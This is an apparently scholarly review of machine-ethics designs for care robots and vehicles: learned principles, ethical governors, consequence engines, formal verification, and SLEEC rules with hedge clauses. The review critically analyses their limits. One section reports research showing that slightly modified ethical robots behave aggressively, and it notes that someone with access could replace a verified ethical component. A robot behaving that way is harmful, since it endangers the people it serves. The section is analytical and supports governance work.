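| Engage | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The principle ranks "remind" highest. Reminding is the only action that honours a commitment, presumably because a reminder is due. When the perceptions change, the tree produces a new table, and the ranking may change.

Because the principle ranks every action, it can send the robot to help someone as well as stop it from doing harm. Anderson and Anderson see this as the important difference between their approach and a system that only checks whether an action is acceptable.

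### The comparison with five ethicists

To check whether GenEth's rules match expert opinion, Anderson and Anderson devised what they call an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposed test of machine intelligence. Ethicists and the program answer the same questions, and the program passes if enough of its answers match theirs.

The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four fields: medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 60% of the questions were cases from which GenEth had learned its rules, including six of the eight on assisted driving. One of the two new driving questions was "The driver is mildly exceeding the speed limit".

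Five ethicists each answered 28 questions, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched GenEth's. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who matched on every question. The other four matched on 95 of 112 answers (85%), with individual rates from 75% to 89%. All five agreed with GenEth on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

The 88% agreement is well above the rate expected from guessing, which is about half if each question offers two actions. But it combines results from training cases and new ones. On a training case, GenEth is bound to give the verdict it was trained on, so a match shows only that another ethicist shares that verdict. Only the new cases, about 11 of the 28, test whether the rules extend correctly beyond the training cases.

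Anderson and Anderson expect to improve the result by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. That would probably raise agreement, but it would also make the test easier, because identifying the relevant features is part of the ethicist's work. A robot at a patient's bedside has to identify them without that help.

### Consensus and the number of cases

The method relies on ethicists agreeing. For MedEthEx, the verdicts came from a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's ethicist, whose views Anderson and colleagues say reflect a general consensus. They chose medicine partly because its ethicists agree more than those in other fields. Yet the five ethicists disagreed most about whether to try again after a refusal, which is the question MedEthEx addresses.

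Anderson and Anderson respond that they limit themselves to areas of consensus, and that a machine is less likely to work in such a sensitive field anyway. They add that GenEth can show whether two ethicists who disagree see different features in a case, see the same features to different degrees, or weigh them differently. This is an advantage over arguing without written scores. It does not settle whether ethicists are the right people to ask. In an article, the robotics site Robohub instead asked its readers about a similar case of refused medicine.

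A rule learned from few cases can also fail badly on a new one. GenEth's final rule for assisted driving came from six cases, and one of its clauses makes an action preferable whenever it does better at staying in lane, regardless of its other effects. Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child. Taking control would keep the car in its lane and hit the child, so it scores +1 on staying in lane and −1 on preventing harm. Leaving the driver alone scores −1 on staying in lane and +1 on preventing harm. Taking control is preferable under the lane clause because it scores 2 points higher on staying in lane, but leaving her alone is preferable under another clause because it scores 2 points higher on preventing harm. The rule therefore ranks the two actions as equal.

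None of the six cases set staying in lane against somebody's safety, so the program learned no limit on the lane clause. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that the rule does not cover every interaction between duties and say that more cases would probably refine it. GenEth's help system also suggests what kind of case to add next. One verdict on the case of the child would expose this fault, but someone has to think of that case first. The Andersons' main argument for ethical principles was that designers cannot foresee every situation.

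They also defend inductive logic programming as better suited than statistical learning to small sets of examples. It produces a rule that people can read, so a reader can find the fault in the lane clause. A neural network trained on the same six cases might have the same fault, but there would be no clause to inspect.

### Scores and perceptions

The learned rule's advice is only as good as the scores people give it. If the worker in the antibiotic case decides that the patient's family has pressured him, the patient's refusal no longer counts as fully autonomous, and accepting it scores +1 on autonomy instead of +2. The differences for trying again are then (+4, +4, −2), so the rule recommends it. This one-point change, which depends on the worker's judgement of the patient's state of mind, reverses the advice in a case where the patient may die.

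MedEthEx can ask the worker questions before it settles on a score. The reminder rule has a narrower autonomy scale, from −1 to +1, and its harm clause does not include autonomy. The robot therefore notifies the overseer whether a resident is confused or understands the danger and has decided against the medicine. One defense of this is that a nurse can then find out which is the case, but the robot leaves the ethical question for the nurse to answer.

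The later robot's scores come from the decision tree, which the Andersons derived from examples that the project's ethicist supplied. Ten yes-or-no perceptions allow 1,024 combinations, though some could never occur, and each combination needs 42 scores. The tree therefore has to extend the ethicist's examples to many situations she never scored. The comparison with the five ethicists tested GenEth's verdicts, not this tree. Some of the tree's scores are hard to explain. In the table above, reminding a patient about her medicine scores −1 for doing her good, while looking for a task scores +1.

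Probability raises a similar problem. A missed dose with a 5% chance of causing severe harm could reasonably score −2, −1 or 0, and the principle does not determine which. Anderson and Anderson answer that time and probability affect the scores but are not ethical features themselves, so other parts of the system should handle them before the principle is applied. This keeps the principle short, but it moves much of the ethical judgement into parts of the system that ethicists have not checked.

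The robot also has to rely on its perceptions. "Refused medication" is either true or false, and none of the ten perceptions records why the patient refused. Liao and colleagues add a way to detect and handle contradictory perceptions using formal argumentation, a kind of logic in which conclusions rest on assumptions and one argument can defeat another by attacking an assumption behind it.

The same logic is meant to explain the robot's choices. The Andersons had long presented explanation as a strength of explicit principles, but Liao and colleagues, who include both of them, concede that the existing robot could not explain its actions because too much of its knowledge was implicit in the tree and the training cases. In their design, successful arguments show why the robot chose an action, and failed ones show why it rejected the others. A mistaken perception that fits with all the rest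 would still go undetected.

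## Separate modules that check a robot's choices

The Andersons' eldercare robot uses its learned principle to choose everything it does, from charging its battery to notifying a nurse. A more modest design keeps the robot's ordinary controller and adds an ethical governor to check the controller's choices. Some governors can only veto an action, while others can rank the available actions or substitute a new one.

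Suppose a car's planner proposes passing a cyclist while leaving only a narrow gap. A governor that can only veto actions would block the manoeuvre and leave the planner to find another. A governor that ranks actions would place passing with a wide gap above passing with a narrow one. A governor that can substitute actions could keep the car behind the cyclist, even if the planner had not listed that option.

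If the ethical rules are in a separate component, an inspector can read them in one place and engineers can reuse the component in another robot. Verification also becomes more realistic. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, point out that software which plans or learns is inherently hard to verify, whereas engineers can write a small ethical component with verification in mind. However, the component can use only the information it receives from the rest of the robot.

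The design goes back to 2009, when Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues described a governor that would stop a military robot from taking any lethal action that broke the laws of war. Arkin told Robohub that he wanted the architecture to be general, and gave healthcare as an example.

### A governor for patients and caregivers

People with Parkinson's disease can lose control of their facial muscles and look blank whatever they feel. Caregivers may then misread them and give them worse care. Shim and Arkin, in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, designed a governor for a robot that sits with a patient and a caregiver and steps in when either person's dignity is at risk. Unlike Arkin's military governor, which checked the robot's own plans, this one monitors the two people, and the robot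 stays out of their conversation until a rule is triggered.

The governor works in four steps:

1. It turns data from microphones, a pressure sensor in the patient's seat and the patient's records into true-or-false statements, such as "patient's voice over threshold".
2. It compares these statements with six rules.
3. If several rules fire, it puts them in order of priority. Safety comes first, and the program chooses at random between rules of equal priority.
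4. It picks a phrase and a gesture. If the robot has already tried a response and the behaviour continued, it picks a different one.

| Rule | When it fires | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| No yelling | The patient's voice stays well above his own average, which the robot measures in the first few minutes | Suggests calming down |
| No foul language | Speech recognition counts too many offensive words | Suggests calming down |
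| No interrupting | The patient talks over the caregiver, apart from listening noises such as "uh-huh" | Suggests calming down |
| No withdrawal | The patient stays quiet for too long | Asks if he feels bad, or tells a joke |
| Stay in the session | The seat sensor registers nobody for too long | Asks him to come back |
| Safety first | The situation matches a risk to the patient or caregiver that the system has on file | Says it is not safe and asks them to stop |

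Shim and Arkin planned to set the thresholds by experiment. The time limit on the empty seat, for example, is meant to keep the robot from calling a patient back when he has only shifted his weight.

Five of the six rules concern only the patient's conduct. No rule applies if the caregiver shouts or interrupts, although the project began out of concern that caregivers misunderstand patients. The rules on anger come partly from a manual on outpatient treatment for substance abuse, which may explain the focus on patients. An occupational therapy expert on Parkinson's disease reviewed the rules and asked for changes so that the robot would not blame patients, and Shim and Arkin revised the robot's responses. They kept the rule that a patient is obliged to stay until the session ends, even though a competent adult is normally free to leave. This rule does little harm because the robot only asks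 the patient to return, but it shows that a governor can enforce a norm just as readily even if it is questionable.

The team later put the governor on a humanoid robot and, according to Winfield and colleagues, tested four scenarios: yelling, silence, leaving the room and safety. In the safety scenario, the robot might warn the adviser that the patient had previously reacted badly to the medicine being offered. *Intervening Ethical Governor*, Shim's page about the project, explains that the researchers filmed these interventions, showed the videos to people aged 60 or older and interviewed them about whether the robot had responded appropriately. Such interviews can show whether an intervention looks rude or badly timed, but not whether the robot improves a real relationship between a patient and a caregiver, which Shim and Arkin had hoped to examine in a clinic.

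Arkin's group has since looked for a broader basis for its rules. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) surveyed ordinary adults and ethics experts about a robot that helps an older adult sort pills or plays a game with a child. When the older adult was sorting the pills badly, the ordinary adults were wary of letting the robot deceive her. The experts also found reasons for caution under most of the ethical theories they applied.

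### Predicting what each action would do

The healthcare governor mostly responds to behaviour that has already begun. In 2014 Winfield, Blum and Liu presented a robot whose governor evaluates actions before the robot takes them. This governor, called a consequence engine, runs a simulation of the robot and its surroundings for each action open to the robot, predicts what would happen to the robot and anyone nearby, and scores the results.

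*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) explains the scoring with the example of a person walking towards a hole. The person and the robot each score 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling in. The table applies these scores to three possible actions.

| Robot's action | Person | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on towards its goal | Falls in: 10 | Safe: 0 |
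| Stand still | Falls in: 10 | Safe: 0 |
| Block the person's path | Collision: 4 | Collision: 4 |

The engine then checks whether the person is equally safe whatever the robot does. If so, the robot chooses among its ordinary safe actions. If not, it takes the action with the lowest score for the person. Here the robot blocks the path, although it would normally avoid a collision.

Adding the two columns would give the same answer here, since blocking totals 8 and the other actions total 10. But if blocking the path also sent the robot into the hole, the total for blocking would rise to 14, and a robot that minimised the total would let the person fall. Under the short rule, the robot would still block the path, because its own score doesn't count once the person is at risk.

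The robot that Winfield, Blum and Liu built in 2014 scored each action with a weighted sum of progress towards the goal, danger to itself, danger to others and closeness to others, and took the action with the best result. Dennis and colleagues note that such a sum behaves like the rule if the weights are suitable, as they were in this robot. Its ethical priorities therefore depended on the choice of a few weights.

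The experiments used small, simple robots called e-pucks. One had to reach a target without falling into a hole, while others stood in for people and headed towards the hole. The stand-ins turned to avoid collisions, so the first robot could save one by getting in its way.

The robot never fell into the hole. When one stand-in was at risk, the robot diverted it every time. With two at risk, the robot saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%, so it saved neither in roughly 42%. Dennis and colleagues do not report the number of runs, so the precision of these percentages is unclear. They attribute the variation to noise, to which stand-in moved first and to whether the robot had time to reach both. Since the robot always succeeded with one stand-in, it might have done better by picking one and sticking with it. The scores rank the actions available at each moment but do not provide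 a plan for a rescue that takes several moves.

The set-up also made the robot's task easier than it would be in a hospital. A motion-capture system tracked the robot, so it did not have to rely only on its own sensors. The stand-ins reliably turned away from obstacles, whereas a confused patient might walk into the robot or around it.

Critics object that a robot like this is just "safety plus", a machine built to a slightly wider idea of safety. Winfield and colleagues reply with the case of a child who is looking at her phone and about to walk into a hole in the pavement. A passer-by who stops her keeps her safe, but also acts morally, because she foresaw the harm and acted out of care. For a robot, they say, the care comes from its designers. But the designers of a guard rail care about people too, so the same reasoning would apply to a guard rail. A better answer is that the robot gives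 up its own task and accepts a collision to spare somebody a worse harm, which a guard rail cannot do. Winfield and colleagues also quote a moral philosopher's more limited verdict that the robot can take account of one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of its actions for people, without necessarily choosing the right action overall.

Vanderelst and Winfield later moved the idea to Nao, the small humanoid that the Andersons also used. In *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), they add the engine as an "ethical layer" on top of an ordinary robot controller. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes how it runs. The controller's three layers set goals such as "deliver package", break them into tasks and turn the tasks into movements. Every few seconds, the ethical layer predicts the results of the current plan and checks them against Isaac Asimov's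 fictional laws of robotics, which require a robot to protect humans, obey them and preserve itself, in that order. Harm to a human carries the largest penalty. If the layer predicts a violation, it interrupts the controller and gives the robot a new goal. The robot returns to its delivery afterwards.

A check every few seconds may be enough for a robot carrying a package along a corridor. A car approaching a cyclist from behind has less time to react, so its governor would have to run as fast as its trajectory planner.

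### What model checking proved

Running a robot many times can reveal faults but cannot rule them out. Dennis and colleagues wanted a guarantee that the consequence engine would choose as its designers intended, so they rewrote it as a software agent, a program with explicit beliefs and goals, and used model checking. This is a form of formal verification in which a computer checks whether a stated property holds in every possible run of a system.

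Their version ranks the kinds of actor, with humans above robots, and filters the actions one kind at a time:

```
harm(action, kind) = sum of the severity scores predicted
                     for all actors of that kind

1. Keep the actions with the lowest harm(action, human).
2. Of those, keep the actions with the lowest harm(action, robot).
3. Of those, take the action that ends nearest the goal.
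```

Progress towards the goal cannot make up for harm to a human, because the program checks progress only after applying the ethical filters. The first line adds up the harm to each human, so the score also depends on how many are harmed. If one fall scores 10, an action that leaves two humans to fall scores 20.

The test world was a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre and the robot and two humans along one side. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. Model checking showed that the robot always reached its target, but that the humans sometimes fell into the hole. This happened because in some positions the hole lay between the robot and a human, and the robot had no safe way across.

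Dennis and colleagues therefore proved the weaker claim that if the robot believes a human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to her, it will never afterwards believe that she has fallen into the hole. "Believes" means only that the program has stored the statement as true. The proof holds for each of the two humans.

This is surprising, because a robot that could reach either human but not both would have to abandon one. That dilemma, in which the e-pucks failed in 42% of runs, never arose on the grid used for the proof. The robot could not tell that the humans were in danger until they had moved, and by then its own first move had taken it to the far corner. Whenever both humans were at risk, the hole lay between the robot and the second human, so the proof's guarantee did not cover her. Dennis and colleagues call this an artefact of the set-up.

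The proof is unusually strong in one respect, because the model checker examined the running Java program itself rather than a simplified description of it. But the e-pucks ran an earlier version in Python, which the proof does not cover. The proof also depends on a small grid, known rules for how people move, and a program that always has correct information about who is in danger.

Dennis and Fisher extended the method in 2016 with Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster. Their system, Ethan, deals with emergencies in unmanned aircraft. They assume that testing or verification has already made normal behaviour acceptable. In an emergency, a planning system proposes several plans and labels each with the principles it would violate. Ethan's ethical policy ranks these principles by importance, as Charisi and colleagues explain, and Ethan selects the least unethical plan.

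Suppose an aircraft with a failing engine has three plans. The first would hit people, the second would damage a building, and the third would break a rule of the air by crossing another aircraft's path at a safe distance. If the policy ranks harm to people as the worst violation and breaking a rule of the air as the least serious, Ethan chooses the third plan.

Model checking showed that Ethan selects a plan that violates a principle only when every other available plan is worse according to the policy. The proof does not check whether the planner labels plans correctly. If the planner overlooks a group of walkers in a field and labels a landing there as harmless, Ethan will choose the field, and the aircraft may kill the walkers without contradicting the proof. The proof also does not show that the policy puts the principles in the right order, or that the planner proposed the best possible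 plan.

Nallur objects that this kind of verification assumes a single, foreseen context in which only one plan could apply. The claim about a single plan seems mistaken, since Ethan is designed to choose among several. But Nallur is right about the context, because somebody has to write the policy before the emergency happens. The Andersons' argument about unforeseen situations therefore also applies to a verified governor.

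*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) discusses the verified consequence engine alongside the Andersons' comparison of their program with ethicists. Ethicists can tell designers that a ranking is wrong, but a handful of test questions will not find every programming error. Model checking takes the ranking as given and can find a departure from it in any situation modelled.

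### Evidence and options from outside the governor

Dennis and Fisher find that most demonstrations avoid the problem of evidence. Researchers either interpret situations in very simple ways or supply ready-made facts, then concentrate on what the program does with them. Simulation works for collisions because physics determines who will hit whom, but it is little use for predicting whether a robot will override somebody's free choice or whether a piece of news will embarrass a patient in front of her family.

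Dennis and Fisher think a robot may have to find out what people want before it decides whether to step in. Their example is a home-support robot whose owner smokes. People may smoke in their own homes, so the robot should check that the owner knows the dangers and then leave him alone. In the tablet case, the robot would ask the patient why she refused before deciding whether to call a nurse. A governor that only vetoes actions cannot do this, because asking a question is a new action that something else has to propose.

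Even a governor that ranks actions needs a suitable set of options to rank. The first consequence engine divided the area around the robot into a limited number of positions and tested them all. That would take too long for a more complicated robot, so the Nao version considered only a few options, which the ordinary controller generated. Ethics and control were therefore not fully separate, because, as Dennis and Fisher observe, the controller was already using ethical considerations implicitly when it proposed rescues for the ethical layer to choose. When Dennis and Fisher wrote, the Bristol researchers were trying to let the layer request more options if none was good enough.

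Dennis and Fisher propose splitting the governor into several "evidential reasoners" and a central arbiter. Each reasoner would assess one feature of an action, using whatever method suits that feature, and the arbiter would weigh their reports. For the overtaking car, one reasoner might simulate collisions while another checked the traffic rules. Engineers could then verify the arbiter separately from the accuracy of the reports. Dennis and Fisher had not built this system, and they acknowledge that it solves none of the problems they list. However, the split would make clear which part failed when a correct arbiter acts on a wrong report.

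### The same design turned to harm

A robot that can predict what will hurt a person can use that prediction to protect or hurt them. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) showed this in three experiments where slight modifications made an ethical robot behave competitively or even aggressively. They concluded that building ethical robots necessarily makes unethical ones easier to build.

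How much a governor adds to this danger depends on the machine. A self-driving car has to predict where pedestrians and cyclists will go whether or not it has a governor, so someone could misuse those predictions either way. A hospital delivery robot needs to know very little about the people it passes. If its makers added a model of each patient's weaknesses so that the robot could protect her, they would be giving it a new capability.

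Nallur warns that a mistake in the code that sets the penalties could also completely reverse the Nao robot's priorities, even if the program ran without an error. Model checking is a good defence against such mistakes, because a reversed ranking would violate the property the designers had stated. It does not protect against someone with access to the robot replacing the verified component. A separate module may make that replacement easier, for the same reason that it makes reuse easier.

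Vanderelst and Winfield still favour ethical robots, but argue that engineering alone cannot prevent misuse and that governance backed by legislation must. Without it, they expect ethical robots to increase the risk of malpractice. As part of such governance, Winfield and colleagues suggest that a panel of users, ethicists, lawyers and civil society representatives examine a robot's ethical rules before it enters service. The robot would log every ethical decision, and reviewers would check all of them during a probationary period. These measures would catch a careless manufacturer more reliably than a malicious owner, who could alter the robot after probation ended.

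## Written rules with exceptions for nursing robots

An ethical governor checks a robot against rules, and in most of the experiments a small team of researchers wrote those rules. In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) wanted patients, carers, lawyers and ethicists to take part, and developed a method for turning their concerns into instructions a robot can follow. They call these instructions SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them.

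The five kinds of norm overlap, but each adds its own requirements. A care robot that respects an older woman's dignity might call her by the title she prefers (social), keep her medical details confidential (legal), let her make her own tea if she wants to (ethical), leave doors open so she can move around (empathetic) and help her into religious dress (cultural).

Every SLEEC rule has a default response to some event. It may also have hedge clauses, which begin with "unless" and replace the default in particular circumstances.

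### From a principle to a rule

Townsend and colleagues' example is a robot that helps people dress at home. It has moving arms, cameras, speech recognition and a touch screen. It also receives data from the user's smartwatch, controls the lights and curtains, and can call a human support team. Writing its rules involves five tasks:

1. Choose the principles that matter for this robot. Townsend and colleagues start from Ross's seven duties and add others from medical ethics, law, professional codes and cultural sources.
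2. Find a proxy for each principle, meaning something definite that can stand in for it. Assent, for example, stands in for autonomy.
3. Match the proxies to what the robot can sense and do. Speech recognition lets it hear whether the user assents. If a rule needs an ability that the robot lacks, the designers must add the ability or drop the rule.
4. Write default rules, such as "when the robot cannot find a garment, it tells the user".
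5. Ask what could go wrong with each default, and add hedge clauses. A new clause can raise new concerns, so the group repeats this step until nobody has any left.

Matching proxies to abilities can change the robot's design. For instance, the support team could see the user on a video call, but she may be half dressed when the robot needs help. The robot therefore also needs to be able to make voice-only calls, and one default rule allows video only if she is fully dressed.

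A proxy always omits part of what it stands for. If a robot asks whether it may continue and gets no answer, the user may be refusing, or she may be asleep or hard of hearing. Townsend and colleagues concede that privacy rules do not capture everything involved in respecting privacy. They also expect some disagreements to remain after the discussion, and describe their method as a proof of concept.

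### The curtain rule

One of the dressing robot's default rules is to open the curtains when the user asks. The rule respects her autonomy, but if she is undressed it also exposes her to the neighbours. The finished rule has two hedge clauses:

```
When the user asks the robot to open the curtains, open them,
   unless she is undressed,
      in which case keep them closed and tell her why,
   unless she is highly distressed,
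      in which case open them.
```

Once she has asked, there are four possible situations.

| Undressed? | Highly distressed? | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Opens the curtains |
| No | Yes | Opens the curtains |
| Yes | No | Keeps them closed and explains |
| Yes | Yes | Opens the curtains |

The last row is debatable. In the Andersons' MedEthEx, a patient's refusal counted for less if depression or distorted thinking might have caused it. Under the curtain rule, an undressed user's request counts for more when she is highly distressed. One defence is that refusing her could worsen her distress, which would be a greater harm than the loss of privacy. But a nurse would probably offer her a dressing gown first, and the rule doesn't include that option.

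In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) consider a care robot that gives out medicine, where respecting the patient's wishes may conflict with preventing harm. The best course depends partly on how urgently the patient needs the medicine. People have to settle such conflicts before the robot enters service. In the paper's approach, the people consulted decide what the robot should do, and the robot follows rules they have approved. Townsend and colleagues ask these people to imagine that they do not know their own place in society, so that any of them might turn out to be the patient, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. Townsend and colleagues do not claim that the resulting choice is morally correct.

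### An exact meaning for "unless"

Programmers can easily misread "unless". "Open the curtains unless she is undressed" seems to imply that the curtains must stay closed if she is undressed. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, argue that the sentence only suggests this and that it isn't part of the meaning. They compare it with "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome." A speaker can add, without contradicting herself, that Ana may join remotely from Rome, so the original sentence leaves open whether Ana attends when she is there.

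The difference matters once a rule has more than one exception. If a programmer gave the clause about undress the stronger meaning, a request from an undressed and highly distressed user would require the robot both to open the curtains and to keep them closed.

In a SLEEC rule, the words "in which case" supply the missing instruction. Troquard and colleagues translate the whole curtain rule into three statements of ordinary logic:

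```
asked and not undressed                         → open
asked and undressed and not highly distressed   → keep closed and explain
asked and undressed and highly distressed       → open
```

Exactly one of these lines applies whenever the user asks. Standard logic software can then work out the robot's obligation from the facts, as Troquard and colleagues show with short programs in two logic programming languages.

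The choice of software also affects how the robot handles missing facts. Both of their programs treat anything not on record as false. If the cameras have not established that the user is dressed, the robot treats her as undressed, which is a cautious mistake. If it has no reading of her distress, it treats her as calm, which may not be cautious. In ordinary logic, a missing fact stays unknown, so for a calm user whose state of dress is unknown, the three lines produce no obligation either way, and the designers have to decide what the robot does next.

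In this translation, a hedge clause takes effect only if every earlier condition in the rule is also true. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule language in which the last hedge clause whose condition is true decides the response. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and Townsend all worked on the original 2022 method, so even researchers close to the method have not settled on one meaning. The two conventions give the same response in all four rows of the curtain table, because the default and the last clause both open the curtains. They can give different responses for a rule whose last clause deals with an emergency.

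Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether an obligation follows from a set of SLEEC rules is coNP-complete, which means every known method can take exponentially longer as the input grows. This is the worst case, where facts are unknown or rules interact in complicated ways. If every condition is known to be true or false and the rules name simple actions, the robot can just check the clauses in order.

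### Conditions that hold by degree

A person can be partly dressed or somewhat distressed, but the curtain rule requires a yes-or-no answer. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) addresses this with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1.

For dress, the user gives each kind of garment a value and sets a threshold for counting as dressed. In their example the threshold is 0.8, and the values are:

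- 1 for a dress
- 0.8 for nightwear
- 0.5 for trousers or a skirt
- 0.4 for a top
- 0.1 for items such as socks or a hat

The robot takes the highest value in each group and adds them up. A T-shirt and trousers come to 0.9, so the user counts as dressed. A T-shirt and socks come to 0.5, so she does not, and a second pair of socks would make no difference. The result is still a yes or no, but it reflects the user's own idea of modesty rather than the programmer's.

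Distress takes more work. The robot has the user's age and measures her blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. Each measurement can belong partly to "low", partly to "medium" and partly to "high". A table of rules assigns a level of distress to every combination, worth 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high. The final score is an average in which the rules that fit the measurements best count most:

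```
distress = sum of (value of each rule × its fit) / sum of all the fits
```

Assadi and Inverardi's example produces a score of 0.635. This is above their cut-off of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains for an undressed user. They chose 0.6 because, they say, high distress dominates above that point, but their formula does not guarantee this. If medium distress fits the measurements with a weight of 0.55 and high distress with 0.45, the score is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.635, even though medium distress is the better fit. A cut-off of 0.65 would have kept the curtains closed.

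The fuzzy version therefore still relies on judgement but makes it visible. A nurse can ask for a number other than 0.6, which she could not do with the words "highly distressed". She might also question the measurements. For a 40-year-old, the example counts a heart rate as fully high only above 180 beats a minute, roughly the most a person of that age reaches in hard exercise. A frightened patient lying in bed would rarely reach that rate. Assadi and Inverardi present the method as an illustration and have not tried it on a robot.

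### Finding contradictions before the robot runs

When lawyers, nurses and engineers all contribute rules, two sensible rules can contradict each other without anyone noticing. Calinescu and colleagues show this with ALMI, a project that programmed a mobile robot with an arm to help a person with mild mental and physical impairments at home. The robot helps her cook pasta, and it calls for help after a fall or a fire. Two of its rules are:

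- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless she does not assent, in which case do not call for four minutes.

Suppose the user falls and says that she does not want help, and half a minute later the smoke alarm sounds. The fire rule requires a call within two and a half minutes of the fall. The fall rule forbids any call until four minutes have passed. The robot cannot obey both. (Calinescu and colleagues' own explanation gives the ban as three minutes, which leads to the same contradiction.)

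A toolkit called SLEEC-TK finds conflicts between rules. It translates each rule into a precise description of the sequences of events the rule allows, including clock ticks. A model checker then examines the rules two at a time and reports a conflict if no robot could always obey both.

The toolkit also reports redundant rules, where obeying one rule always means obeying another. If somebody added "when the smoke alarm sounds, call within four minutes", the new rule would be redundant, because a robot that calls within two minutes already complies with it. Redundancy is harmless at first but can cause trouble later if someone updates one rule and forgets the other.

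Checking rules in pairs can miss a fault in the rules as a whole. A second tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, turns the entire set into logical formulas and gives them to a solver, a program that searches for a situation in which all the formulas are true. Users also specify which outcomes the rules must prevent and which tasks the robot must still be able to do. If the solver finds a sequence of events that obeys every rule but ends in a forbidden outcome, the rules are too weak. If it finds none in which the robot can do a necessary task while obeying the rules, they are too strict.

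ALMI's fall rule turned out to be too strict. It barred the robot from calling for help without the user's assent, which an unconscious person cannot give. Calinescu and colleagues changed the exception so that it applies only if the user is responsive and does not assent. The robot therefore needed a new way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether the user answers.

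They resolved the conflict with the fire rule by cutting the ban from four minutes to one, so the robot always has time to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. But the change weakens the protection for a conscious person who refuses help after a fall, even when there is no fire. Her refusal now prevents a call for only one minute, after which the rule neither requires nor forbids one. Keeping the four minutes and adding an exception for fire would have protected her better. When a model checker detects that two rules conflict, people still have to decide which one takes priority.

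The toolkit can also check a robot's design against its rules. In one flawed ALMI design, the robot put its current task first. When the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, the robot took five minutes to call for help, although the rule allowed only four. The toolkit printed the sequence of events that led to the delay, so the engineers could see what to change.

If people cannot agree on a set of rules, or the robot cannot follow them, Calinescu and colleagues would cancel the project and count that as a good outcome. They have no firm test for when a set of rules is complete enough to stop adding exceptions.

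### Enforcing the rules while the robot works

Consistent rules still need software that applies them at the right moment. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built SLEEC@run.time to do this. It is an ethical governor that can give the robot new tasks as well as block its actions.

The example is a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes keep to their diet and exercises in a rehabilitation centre. It follows nine rules. For instance, if a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why she cannot eat yet, unless her glucose is low, in which case it gives her an approved snack and tells the nurse. If someone asks for a patient's medical data, the robot shares it, unless the patient has not consented or the person has no authority to see it.

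The system works in a loop:

1. A monitor reads the robot's sensors and turns the readings into the conditions that appear in the rules. A room at 26°C or above, for example, counts as "too warm".
2. An enforcer applies the rules to these conditions and lists the robot's obligations.
3. An executor turns each obligation into tasks that the robot knows how to perform.
4. The robot's ordinary control software carries out these tasks ahead of anything it had already planned.

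The rules run on a separate server, so staff can replace them without rewriting the rest of the robot's software. De Sanctis and colleagues suggest that a centre could use this to adapt the rules to different places or individual patients.

To test the system, they generated 750 cases with random values for the conditions and worked out in advance which obligations the rules implied. The system produced the expected obligations in all 750. No patients took part, and a small wheeled robot stood in for the humanoid. The conditions and the robot's perception and actions were simulated.

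The robot received its obligation an average of 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and the longest delay was 104 milliseconds. A patient would not notice this, but the delay would matter more on the road, where a car at 50 km/h travels about a metre in 76 milliseconds.

Applying the rules took 1.68 milliseconds of the average time, and most of the rest went to passing messages and other processing. De Sanctis and colleagues also tested 110 artificial rule sets with 20 to 1,200 clauses, counting both defaults and hedge clauses. The time needed to apply the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. The rehabilitation robot has only about 23 clauses, and even sets of around 300 could take less than 300 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a nursing robot.

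The team also ran one of the nine rules on ARI, a real humanoid robot. ARI displayed an exercise and, when the conditions required it, asked the user whether to rest, stop or continue. The prototype does not yet handle delays or deadlines, although two of the nine rules include one. The mealtime rule, for example, gives the robot five minutes to wake a sleeping patient gently before it must alert a nurse.

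### What the 750 matches measure

The expected answers in the 750 cases came from the rules. A perfect score therefore shows that the software follows its rules, but it is no evidence that the rules are right.

The exercise rule shows how far apart the two can be. When a patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. The rule has three hedge clauses:

- unless she did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case encourage her
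- unless she has already been encouraged, in which case ask her what she wants to do
- unless she has a physical problem caused by the exercises, in which case suspend the session and alert the nurse

De Sanctis and colleagues use Troquard and colleagues' convention, so the clause about physical problems takes effect only if both earlier clauses apply. The table compares this convention with the one Calinescu and colleagues describe, for a patient who has stopped exercising because of a physical problem.

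| Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | If all earlier conditions must hold | If the last true clause decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Show the next exercise | Suspend and alert the nurse |
| No | Yes | Show the next exercise | Suspend and alert the nurse |
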